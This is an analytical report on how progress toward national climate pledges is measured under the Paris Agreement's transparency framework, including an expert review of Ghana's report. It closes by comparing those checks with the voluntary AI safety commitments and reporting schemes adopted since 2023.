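| Cut from a baseline scenario | Emissions with the scenario's figure for the same year | Emissions below the scenario |
| Fixed level | Emissions with the target only | Smaller distance, or already below the target |
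| Cut per unit of GDP | Emissions per unit of GDP with the base year and the target | Smaller distance, or already below the target |
| Emissions budget | Share of the budget used with share of the period elapsed | Use in proportion to time |
| Carbon neutrality already reached | Emissions with removals | Balance maintained |
| Peak in emissions | Nothing | No assessment |
| Policies | Reported status of each measure | Measures moving forward |
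| Several targets | Each main indicator separately | Every indicator moving the right way, ignoring peaks |

Budgets get the strictest test because they are the only targets for which pace counts. The secretariat wanted to catch countries that emit too much early and leave the cuts for later, but the test also catches countries that are cutting steadily. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2020 and plans to emit 2 million less each year until it reaches 80 million in 2030. Its budget for the ten years is 890 million tonnes. On that plan, it emits 98 million tonnes in 2021 and 96 million in 2022, a total of 194 million. Its proportional share for two of the ten years is a fifth of the budget, or 178 million, so it appears to have emitted 9 per cent too much. The secretariat found that two of the three countries with budgets were "slightly above the proportional value", as one would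 expect of any country whose emissions are falling on schedule.

The method could not assess peaking pledges, because they usually state no emissions level to measure distance from. A rise in emissions in 2021 therefore counts neither for nor against the country. It will also take some years to tell whether emissions have peaked, since they can fall one year and rise again the next.

### The results

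The 79 Parties that the secretariat examined produced about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020.

| Type of pledge | Parties | Progress | More effort needed | Mixed | Not possible to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline scenario | 28 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Base year | 23 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Several targets | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Fixed level | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Per unit of GDP | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
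| Emissions budget | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon neutrality | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptation or diversification plans that also cut emissions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Fifty countries showed progress, or 63 per cent of all 79 countries and 74 per cent of the 68 that the secretariat could assess. They produced 58.6 per cent of global emissions in 2020.

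The emissions share depends heavily on China. The secretariat gives numbers of countries without naming them, but China must be among the fifty. It emitted 11.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, about 22 per cent of the world total of about 51 billion implied by the synthesis's percentages. The other 78 Parties therefore produced about 53 per cent of global emissions, less than the fifty's 58.6 per cent. China's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.8 per cent in 2021, but the test did not cover its promise to peak them, and it had already passed two of its other targets. Without China, the remaining 49 countries account for at most 37 per cent of global emissions.

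The secretariat did not claim that emissions are falling in countries responsible for most of the world's total, though a reader could easily take the 58.6 per cent to mean that. Its report carefully describes many countries as taking "clear initial steps towards net zero". The web page that introduces the report, UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), describes them as "on their way to net zero", a stronger claim than two years of data can support.

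Twenty of the 79 countries left out table 4, the main progress table, or submitted it blank. For these countries, secretariat staff searched the text of the report for the figures. The secretariat was unable to reach a conclusion on only eleven countries in total, so it must have assessed at least nine of these twenty. The text of a report can therefore substitute for the table, at least if someone reads it closely.

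### Why every baseline pledge passed

All 19 of the baseline pledges that the secretariat could assess showed progress, compared with 15 of 22 base-year pledges. At face value, countries with baseline pledges are doing much better.

Readers can conclude little from this result because, as the secretariat points out, baseline scenarios usually rise. A country with a baseline pledge can therefore pass while its emissions grow, as long as they grow more slowly than its planners projected, whereas a country with a base-year pledge has to cut its emissions.

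The test also doesn't measure how far a country is below its scenario. The invented country from the first section promised to be 20 per cent below its scenario by 2030, and an even pace would have put it 4 per cent below after two years, in 2022. It emitted 106 million tonnes that year against 110 million in the scenario, which is 3.6 per cent below. If the secretariat had tested pace, as it did for budgets, the country would have narrowly failed. Under the test the secretariat used, it would have passed even with emissions of 109.9 million tonnes.

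The pandemic probably helped as well. Scenarios drawn up before 2020 could not have included the recession, so emissions in 2021 and 2022 may have been below the scenario for reasons unrelated to policy. This effect would differ in size by country, and the synthesis does not estimate it.

The perfect score also leaves out nine of the 28 countries with baseline pledges, because the secretariat lacked the data to assess them. It lacked data for only 2 of the 51 other pledges. If all nine had been above their baselines, the pass rate would have been 19 out of 28, or 68 per cent, the same as for base-year pledges. There is no reason to think that all nine would have failed, but governments have a reason not to publish their scenarios year by year, because they cannot fail this test without those figures.

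The 19 verdicts are still correct, because these countries promised to stay below a projection and so far they have done so. The problem is that the secretariat adds the 19 to the 15 and reports one total. Excluding the countries with baseline pledges, 31 of the 49 countries it could assess showed progress, or 63 per cent instead of 74.

### Other types that bend the verdict

All three countries with pledges per unit of GDP also showed progress, and one had already passed its target. Such progress may require little, because emissions per unit of GDP can fall while total emissions rise. According to the synthesis, the combined emissions of the 81 Parties with full inventory data rose by 15.6 per cent between 2005 and 2021, while their combined GDP rose by 46.6 per cent. Their emissions per unit of GDP therefore fell by about 21 per cent. If these countries had jointly pledged to cut emissions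 per unit of GDP, the secretariat would have recorded progress even though their annual emissions grew by almost 5 billion tonnes.

Countries with several targets face the opposite problem. A country counted as making progress only if all its main indicators moved the right way, and eight of the twelve countries got a mixed result. This is partly because each additional indicator is another chance to fail. If each indicator has a 75 per cent chance of moving the right way, independently of the others, a country with one indicator passes three times in four and a country with five passes about one time in four. The secretariat reduced this effect by leaving out supporting indicators, but a government is still more likely to get a clear pass if it promises one thing rather than five.

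### How the secretariat judged pledges made of policies

Of the two countries whose pledges were made up of policies or plans, one had promised to carry out climate measures and the other had promised adaptation or economic diversification plans that would also cut emissions. Moosmann had found no pledge of the second kind in the reports filed by the end of 2024, so either a country reported one in the following months or the secretariat classified a pledge differently.

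The secretariat recorded progress for both countries on the evidence that they were moving forward with their measures in various sectors and had reported the scope and status of each. The secretariat gave no reference point, target level or share of measures that a country must have carried out by a given date. It is hard to see how either country could have failed, short of its government reporting that it had dropped its own policies.

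The secretariat could not apply a stricter test, which would be to check how many measures had moved up a step since the pledge, from planned to adopted or from adopted to implemented, and whether they did so on time. Countries label each measure with one of these three stages, but a first report gives its status at only one point, so measuring progress requires a second report. The synthesis has labels for 4,816 measures from 91 Parties, which reported 75.3 per cent as implemented, 13.6 per cent as adopted and 11.1 per cent as planned.

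Even a good count of measures would give little information about emissions. Countries estimated the tonnes saved, now or in future, for about 44 per cent of their measures, and estimated savings already achieved for only 655 measures, or 14 per cent. The secretariat warns that many estimates compare a policy with market conditions from decades earlier, so the 7.2 billion tonnes of savings that countries expect in 2030 cannot be read as a cut from today's level.

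The two verdicts barely affect the total, since 48 of 66 countries would show progress without them. They matter more as a precedent, because the secretariat relied on the country's own description of its activity when a pledge had no number in it. It did the same when it concluded that all the Parties in the synthesis had started to implement their pledges. Its evidence for that conclusion included new institutions and legal arrangements, which any country that files a report probably has.

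### Two years of data and no outside figures

Two years are too few to show a trend, and some countries reported only one. The pandemic also made these two years unusual. Among the 105 Parties with inventory data for both 2020 and 2021, emissions rose by 4.0 per cent, or 5.2 per cent with land use included, mainly because economies were recovering. The same country can look good or bad depending on the year of comparison. Emissions in 2021 look high beside those of 2020, when factories and airports were closed, and may look low beside those of 2019.

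The secretariat is careful to call its assessment an initial one, but it is less careful in describing the 18 countries with mixed or negative results. It says some of them have "temporarily" moved away from their targets. Two years of data cannot show that a setback is temporary, and they also cannot support the secretariat's expectation of substantial further progress since 2022.

The secretariat also decided not to fill gaps with estimates or outside sources. When a table was unclear, staff checked it only against the text of the same report. This follows the rule that the framework must be non-intrusive, and it avoids disputes with governments over replaced figures. But it also means that a country can avoid being judged by reporting badly. Moosmann notes that governments with incomplete reports have often published the missing information elsewhere. The European Union, for example, had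 put its detailed inventory online in April 2024 but had not filed the required inventory tables by the end of that year. He suggests that research institutes and environmental groups could assemble this scattered data.

The most consequential limit comes from paragraph 93 of the reporting rules, which forbids using projections to judge progress unless a projection is the baseline for the target. The synthesis therefore could not use the European Union's own projection, that it would miss its 2030 target by 167 million tonnes, to judge its progress. The secretariat covered projections in a separate chapter. In it, 30 Parties with 31.7 per cent of global emissions expect their combined emissions to be 8.0 per cent lower in 2030 than in 2020 under existing measures, and 11.5 per cent lower if they also carry out their planned measures. The synthesis does not compare these figures with the same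 Parties' targets.

The argument for the ban is that projections are modelled estimates, and a government should not be penalized for honestly publishing a pessimistic one. Without the ban, some governments might publish more optimistic projections or none. But the ban also stops the secretariat from examining whether a country will keep its promise, which is what most readers want to know.

### What other assessors found

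Other assessors were free to ask that question. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly Emissions Gap Report compares pledges and policies with what the Paris temperature goals require. The 2025 edition, which appeared within days of the synthesis, found seven G20 members likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by a Dutch research institute, adds that the G20 as a whole was not on track for its 2030 pledges.

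The 2026 edition found only six, which Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) lists as China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The European Union is not among them, although NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that its emissions fell in 2025. Emissions rose that year in China, Indonesia and Türkiye, and Türkiye's increase was the second largest of any country, after the United States.

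| | Secretariat's synthesis, 2025 | UNEP's report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the country moved nearer its target? | Will current policies meet the 2030 target? |
| Countries | 79 Parties that had reported | G20 members |
| Latest data | 2022 | 2025, partly preliminary |
| Projections | Not allowed | Central to the method |
| Positive verdicts | 50 of the 68 it could assess | 6 |

For the European Union, the secretariat and UNEP reached different results because of projections. The Union's emissions lie between its starting point and its target, which the secretariat counts as progress, but its policies fall short of the target, which UNEP counts as failure. Promises that depend on foreign money do not explain the difference between their results, since both looked at unconditional targets. In January 2025, Moosmann got a result close to UNEP's by putting targets and projections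 from the countries' own tables in one chart. He found that the United States, the European Union and Japan would all need additional measures. This information was already in the countries' reports, but the rule on projections kept it out of the secretariat's verdicts.

Indonesia is the opposite case. Moosmann notes that its 2030 target is above its current net emissions and in line with its own projections, so the country can let its emissions grow and still meet the target. UNEP's favourable assessment of Indonesia is correct, but it depends on the level of the target as much as on the country's effort.

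India accounts for another part of the difference because it was missing from the synthesis. Mongabay India's *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025) reported that India and more than 100 other countries had not yet filed the standard inventory tables. UNEP could still assess India because it does not depend on the country's own report. UNEP expects India to meet its target for emissions per unit of GDP while its total emissions rise.

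In 2026 the gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would deliver seemed to narrow. According to Mail & Guardian, UNEP found that this was largely because the United States had left the Agreement and UNEP had replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculation. Otherwise there had been little progress. The secretariat's total of 79 Parties still included the United States, so its departure could make a later synthesis look better or worse even if nothing changed in the remaining countries.

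*G20 emissions progress paints "sobering picture" for 2030 targets*, a June 2026 article by the carbon-market news service Carbon Pulse, describes a study with findings similar to UNEP's. The study found that most of the G20 members assessed have to cut emissions faster to meet their 2030 targets, and several large economies have to more than double their recent pace. These findings are compatible with the secretariat's, since a country can move towards its target every year and still miss the deadline.

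### Nearer its own target, or doing enough

Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, assesses whether the targets themselves are good enough. In November 2025 it found that the pledges submitted by then for 2035 had not improved the outlook, the fourth year in a row without a significant improvement, according to TRT World's *World headed for 2.6°C warming as countries miss climate goals* (2025). The synthesis, published two weeks earlier, could not have shown this, because a country's distance to its target does not indicate what the target should be.

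Full delivery of the latest pledges would cut global emissions by 5 to 8 per cent between 2025 and 2030, according to UNEP figures reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), while the path with the lowest possible overshoot of 1.5 °C needs a cut of 18 per cent. By 2035 the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent from their 2025 level, while that path needs a cut of 45 per cent. Warming would reach about 2.6 °C this century even if every country kept its promise and made similar efforts afterwards. The secretariat could have found all 79 countries making progress and on schedule, and the world would still be heading well past the Agreement's goal.

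The secretariat's October 2026 synthesis of pledges gives much the same picture, although it measures cuts from 2019. If countries delivered their pledges in full, including the conditional parts, they would cut emissions by 9 per cent by 2035, compared with the 60 per cent needed for 1.5 °C and the 37 per cent needed for 2 °C, according to Geo News's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

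Measuring each country against its own target is reasonable, because governments agreed to be judged on what they had promised, and a poor country that keeps a modest promise has met that standard. A single test of whether a country is doing enough would need an agreed share of the global cut for each one, and governments gave up on assigning such shares when they replaced the Kyoto Protocol. But on a scale based on its own target, a country can score better by promising less. If the European Union's projection is right, it will have cut its emissions by 51.5 per cent from 1990 and still missed its target, while Indonesia can meet its target with higher emissions than it has now.

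## Expert review, peer questioning and the second round of reports

Independent experts review each country's transparency report, and other governments then question the country in public. Chapters VII and VIII of the 2018 reporting rules (UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1) set out both checks, and neither can lead to a penalty.

### What expert reviewers may and may not do

Reviewers check whether a report follows the reporting rules and consider how far the country has carried out its pledge. They also identify areas for improvement and help developing countries work out what capacity they lack. Governments nominate most of the experts, who must complete a training programme and serve as individuals, not as delegates. Each team has two leaders, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can't review the same country twice in a row.

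Most of the review takes place in a single week. The team should send its first questions at least four weeks before that week, and the country normally has two weeks to answer. At the end of the week the team presents its draft findings. A "recommendation" means the country has not met a mandatory requirement, one worded with "shall", and an "encouragement" covers anything weaker. The country then comments on a draft report before the secretariat publishes the final version.

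Paragraph 149 bars reviewers from making political judgments, assessing whether a country's climate policies are adequate, or questioning a claim to flexibility. It also bars them from reviewing the "adequacy or appropriateness" of the pledge or of the indicators chosen to track it, so a review can't say that an indicator is unsuitable.

Reviewers can still ask whether the country has defined its indicator, given a reference point and explained how the indicator relates to the pledge. They could recommend that the invented country that promises to cut its total emissions by 20 per cent but counts wind turbines explain the link between turbines and total emissions. If the country then writes that wind power replaces coal, it has probably met the requirement and can go on counting turbines.

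One argument for the ban is that the right indicator depends on the pledge, so a reviewer who rejects a country's indicator may in effect be criticizing its pledge. Experts nominated by rival governments would be poorly suited to judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough, which is a political question. But the ban goes further than this argument justifies, because it also stops reviewers from judging technical questions they are well qualified to answer, such as whether a count of turbines can show a 20 per cent cut in emissions.

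### Ghana's review

Ghana's first report went through this process between December 2025 and September 2026. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) describes a pledge to keep 2030 emissions 64 million tonnes below a baseline scenario, with more than half of the cut conditional on support. Ghana's indicator is the sum of the estimated tonnes saved by the 34 policies behind the pledge, so it can't be checked directly against the emissions inventory.

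| Part of the pledge | Saved in 2022 | Target for 2030 | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 9 policies | 13.2 Mt | 24.6 Mt | 54% |
| Conditional, 25 policies | 15.5 Mt | 39.4 Mt | 39% |
| Both | 28.7 Mt | 64.0 Mt | 45% |

*Mt = million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.*

The reviewers reported that 45 per cent of the target had been reached two years into the ten-year period, but concluded that there were "not yet enough data" to assess progress sufficiently. They were more cautious than the secretariat, which had judged most countries' progress in its synthesis from about two years of data.

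The reviewers noted that Ghana's emissions had risen steadily from 2000 to 2022, apart from a dip in 2020, and that emissions per unit of GDP had fallen by 75 per cent since 1990. They did not comment on whether Ghana's chosen indicator was a good one. Reviewers can therefore give readers other measures to compare with a country's own, but they can't say which is better.

Some of the most useful information is in tables that the review's main text hardly discusses. Seven of the twelve key policies saved more in 2022 than Ghana expects them to save in 2030. Composting, for example, is listed at 3.7 million tonnes for 2022 and 1.1 million for 2030. Either Ghana expects these programmes to shrink, or the two columns measure different things. Ghana also expects to save 24 million tonnes, more than a third of its target, by taking part in the international trade in emission cuts, but the 2022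 estimate for that trade was 12,000 tonnes.

Ghana's projections raise a similar question. With all its planned measures, emissions in 2030 would be 43.5 million tonnes below a scenario without measures, well short of 64 million. That scenario may differ from the pledge's baseline, and trading may account for the rest of the gap. The reviewers printed the projections, but paragraph 93 barred them from using the figures to judge progress.

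The review lists 62 recommendations on Ghana's inventory, about half of them on agriculture and land use, and 15 on the rest of its report. Seven of the 15 concern the paragraphs on indicators and the structured summary. The imbalance is probably due in part to reviewers having detailed IPCC methods for checking an inventory but no comparable standard for an indicator.

An official at Ghana's environment ministry answered the team's questions and sent extra material. The government commented on the draft within six weeks, although it had claimed the three months available to developing countries. The delay came before the draft reached Ghana on 1 July 2026. The team should have sent it within two months of the review week in December 2025. The final version is dated 4 September, twenty months after Ghana filed its report and less than four months before the next one was due.

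### Fifty reviews and two unsettled questions

The secretariat completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, 18 of them in the second half of 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. More than 300 experts took part. Seven of the reviews also covered adaptation, which countries can request. The secretariat had scheduled over 30 more for the first half of 2026. At that rate it could complete about 120 in a two-year cycle, slightly fewer than the 126 or more first reports that had arrived by June 2026.

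The format of expert review varies by country. UNFCCC teams travelled to Bogotá in October 2025 to review Colombia and to Lisbon in March 2026 to review Portugal. Developing countries may choose a review held in Bonn, as Ghana did. In May 2026 a team in Kigali reviewed a group of least developed countries together for the first time.

That same month, 87 experts met to compare their experience and make reviews more consistent. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) records their agreement on eight points of guidance. Three of these bear directly on indicators and targets:

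- **Missing tables.** If a country gives information only in prose where a rule requires a table, reviewers should recommend the table. A country may still produce its tables with its own software or include them in the report itself.
- **Conditional targets.** The country, not the team, judges whether it received the support on which a target depends. Reviewers assess progress towards that target only if the country confirms that the conditions were fully met, or asks them to assess it anyway.
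- **The European Union.** Member states share the Union's single indicator, so each should report or refer to projections of the Union's total emissions and not only its own.

At Glasgow, governments left countries some room to report in prose instead of tables. The first point narrows that room, because a country that avoids the tables should now expect a recommendation each time. Many first reports lacked a completed progress table, so the guidance could affect many reviews. The second point would also have mattered for Ghana, whose 45 per cent includes the conditional part of its pledge. The reviewers did not record whether the conditions had been met.

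The experts went less far on recalculated reference points. They advised teams to ask a country how its method for each reporting year matches the method behind its pledge, and to ask it to explain any mismatch with the latest inventory. The answers would help readers of reports like Tunisia's, where the structured summary shows the new reference point but not how the revision changed the trend. The experts also asked the secretariat to collect cases from the reviews.

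The experts could not agree on how to consider progress using the indicators a country has selected, or on what to do when one report covers several pledges. The first disagreement is central to the system, because reviewers must consider whether a country is carrying out its pledge using an indicator whose suitability they can't question. Srivastava (2025) notes in a secretariat presentation, *Experience from the first cycle of BTR reviews*, that lead reviewers had already seen a need to explore how principles such as completeness and comparability apply to information on progress.

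A country that ignores its recommendations may eventually hear from the Paris Agreement's Implementation and Compliance Committee. The committee can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in reports, but in May 2026 it was still looking, with the lead reviewers' help, for criteria to define them. So far it has concentrated on missing reports. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, it agreed to send reminder letters to countries that had not filed a first report. By its March 2026 meeting, 13 Parties had submitted mandatory reports or other communications that the committee was following (UNFCCC, 2026).

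### When governments question one another

The second check is officially called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. Any Party can put written questions to the country on an online platform that opens three months before a public session. The country should answer at least a month before the session, or two weeks before if it claims flexibility. At the session, held during the regular UN climate talks, it gives a presentation and takes more questions. Registered observers may watch but not ask questions, and the secretariat publishes the questions, the answers and a recording.

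If a country hasn't reported within a year of the deadline, the secretariat arranges for it to take part in the session anyway. The secretariat can use other documents for this, such as the country's older national communications, according to C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*.

Expert reviewers are barred from judging a country's indicators, but the chapter on questioning contains no such ban. A government may therefore ask another why it chose an indicator, as long as the question concerns how that country is carrying out its pledge. The country may reply that the question is out of scope, and it need only make its "best efforts" to answer. Its reply is published, so a doubtful indicator could be challenged more openly here than anywhere else in the official process. However, governments have a reason to be gentle, since each of them will face questions in turn.

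C2ES reported in April 2025 that the first session would take place that June, with only the first three countries to file. GIZ's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) describes a retreat in Bangkok a few months later, where about 80 practitioners from 37 countries and various organizations discussed the new process. They said that questions tended to repeat the technical ones from the expert review. The problems they listed with the sessions did not include a dispute over any country's indicator.

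Some participants questioned what the sessions add. Senior officials can't answer detailed technical questions, the sessions compete with negotiations for delegates' time, and a session may take place when the country is already writing its next report. Others wanted to keep the sessions separate from the expert review, so that countries could exchange experience with a "positive vibes" approach. One participant called the sessions among the best at the UN talks because they focus on putting pledges into practice. Exchanging experience is useful, but if governments ask only friendly questions, nobody in the official process will challenge a weak indicator.

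### What practitioners learned

Many of the lessons from Bangkok concern work inside governments. Officials said preparing the first report had brought in new data providers, clarified who was responsible for what and, in some countries, led to legal duties to supply data. For the second report, they planned to start earlier, apply for longer-term funding and have their own experts check drafts before submitting them. They expected quality to replace punctuality as the main concern.

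Participants valued the expert review for helping them improve their reports, but found it slow and thought that some reviewers did not know the reporting rules well. Small administrations struggled with the number of questions and the short time for answering them, often in a foreign language. One suggestion was for the secretariat to help teams recognize what is "good enough", so that they focus on important problems. In 2026 many developing countries told the UNFCCC that they had received too little support to prepare for the review and the questioning.

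Participants found it hard to choose indicators that reflect the progress of their actions, and they wanted better ones, more closely linked to the pledge. They also asked for guidance on changing an indicator between reports, which the rules do not address. A change can replace a poor measure, but it also breaks the data series, and a government could use it to drop a number that looks bad. Reporting the old and new indicators side by side for one cycle would help readers tell whether a government was improving its measure or hiding a bad result.

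One group of countries told the UNFCCC about a related problem. Their targets did not match their inventories because officials had prepared the two with different methods and baselines. An expert review can expose such a mismatch, but the government may have to revise its target to remove it.

### The second reports

UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, the official list of the reports due by 31 December 2026, included inventories from 38 Parties on 20 May, nearly all of them industrialised countries, but no full report with a chapter on progress. No country could therefore have shown a changed indicator in a second report by that date. Any change in later reports will be the country's own decision, since reviewers can't ask for a different indicator.

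The timing of the first reviews will weaken their influence on the second reports. Many countries were still waiting for their final reviews in June 2026, and Ghana received its review in September. Some countries will have to file their second reports before they know what was wrong with their first. Reviews also depend on governments making extra contributions to fund part of the process and releasing their experts from other work.

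Many countries now have one pledge for 2030 and another for 2035, and practitioners found the rules unclear on which one a report should track. The choice matters because the accounting guidance binds a Party only from its second pledge. The lead reviewers have not settled the question, so countries may well make different choices in their second reports.

The United States is not on the list. It is no longer a Party, so it owes no second report, and readers will get no official update to its first. It is no longer subject to expert review or questioning, and it loses its right to question others. An American was one of the two leaders of Ghana's review in December 2025, and future teams may have fewer American experts to draw on. The registry of pledges has been slow to reflect changes in membership. In July 2026, the compliance committee was concerned that the registry still labelled some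 pledges "active" for countries that were no longer, or not yet, Parties (UNFCCC, 2026).

### The review of the rules

The review of the reporting rules, due by 2028, will draw on experience with the expert reviews and the questioning sessions as well as the reports. The Bangkok participants suggested many changes, though GIZ notes that their views varied. Some wanted guidance on changing indicators and on conditional targets, and also wanted to move pledges and their indicators from baseline scenarios towards absolute targets. Absolute targets would make progress easier to check, but adopting them would affect what countries promise as well as how they report, so governments are unlikely to accept the change as a technical correction.

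Other suggestions would lighten the work. Countries without old records could start their inventories later than 1990, for example twenty years before the current year. The expert review could have a clearer, narrower scope and begin with a meeting at which the country explains its circumstances. Governments could hold the peer questioning sessions online or away from the main talks, and limit the number of questions.

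None of the suggestions on indicators or expert review would let reviewers say that an indicator can't show whether a pledge has been met. The practitioners were mostly people who write the reports or are responsible for them, so they had little reason to ask for stricter review. A modest change would let a review team note that an indicator leaves part of a pledge untracked, without proposing a replacement. Governments would probably resist even that if they thought it could lead to reviewers judging their pledges.

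## What AI developers and governments have pledged on safety and how they measure it

Under the Paris Agreement, governments make the pledges and one secretariat collects the reports. In AI, most safety pledges come from companies, especially frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments have hosted the summits and published the texts but promised much less themselves.

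### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to look for risks such as help with weapons or the ability to self-replicate. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model,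 study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

All eight commitments describe actions, and none sets a result to reach. An outsider can ask whether a company red-teamed its new model, but the text sets no minimum amount of testing and no pass mark. The commitment to publish reports is the easiest to check, though companies may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if they think publishing them would be irresponsible.

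Commitments about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful" than models already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. These existing models serve as a reference point, as in a climate pledge, but no inventory records how powerful GPT-4 was, so each company judges for itself whether a new model is covered. Some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (Fortune, 2023).

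### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company pledged to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the company will apply at each.

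The Seoul text also contains the strongest promise in any of these pledges. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, companies said they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. But each company sets its own risk thresholds and decides what counts as sufficient. Companies may also change their approaches as long as they publish the changes and their reasons, according to a copy of the text, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*.

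In a separate promise at Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These risks included help with building biological or chemical weapons. The agreement set no level that any country had to reach.

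### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The nearest thing to a biennial transparency report in AI comes from the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it produced the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor which organisations follow the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 and later revised it after a pilot.

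Both versions leave the choice of measure to the company. The first, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked whether a company used "quantitative and/or qualitative" metrics to evaluate risk, which is almost the wording of the Paris rule on indicators. The second, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, goes into more detail:

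| Subject | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | How the company defines "unreasonable risks" | How it defines the thresholds at which a risk becomes unreasonable |
| Metrics | One question on whether it uses any, and with what caveats | A "Tools used / Metrics used" field after most questions |
| Incident reports | Whether it uses them | How they lead to new risk assessments and corrective action |
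| AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy) | Nothing | Which controls it applies, such as limits on tools or logs of actions |
| Safety research | How it advances research, in prose | Tick boxes for research areas, with a description |

The metrics field refers companies to an OECD catalogue of measures. They can pick one or add their own to it, and none is compulsory. Paris negotiators similarly listed optional examples of indicators. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead, just as a country may report the progress of a law.

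The tick boxes should at least make it possible to count how many companies use outside red teams or test their models in isolated environments, but they don't measure how good the tests are. A company that hires two outsiders for an afternoon can tick the same box as one that hires fifty for a month.

An organisation that takes part must answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for acting against its own submission, but someone other than its staff would probably have to notice.

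Climate reviewers at least check whether a country has defined its indicator and explained its method. Nobody does this for the Hiroshima reports.

Organisations filed 25 reports in the first round, and the OECD analysed the earliest 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. The OECD published 35 more between the start of October and 19 November 2026. By then, 15 of the 24 organisations named in the first round had filed again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Amazon had not, although its only report was more than a year old. Neither Meta nor xAI is named on the list, though one American entry in each round has no name. The list also includes a Korean preparatory school and RATP, the Paris transport operator, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many frontier developers take part.

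### New Delhi and the White House accord

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced one text for governments and another for companies. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the government text, a non-binding declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes its aims as broad and its operational details as thin. In a summit text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, participants promise to foster shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", a phrase that also appears in the guiding principles of the Paris reporting rules.

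The companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers, committed to publishing anonymous, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems. They also committed to improving the testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts while "preserving flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

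The OECD has since added both commitments to its questionnaire. The question on usage statistics asks for a yes or no and a link, so that promise is unusually easy to check, but it concerns the economic effects of AI and has no direct bearing on severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained to Nolan that participants had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors but left both out of the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

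In September 2026 the White House returned to the subject. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord has four layers, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes them at length:

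1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

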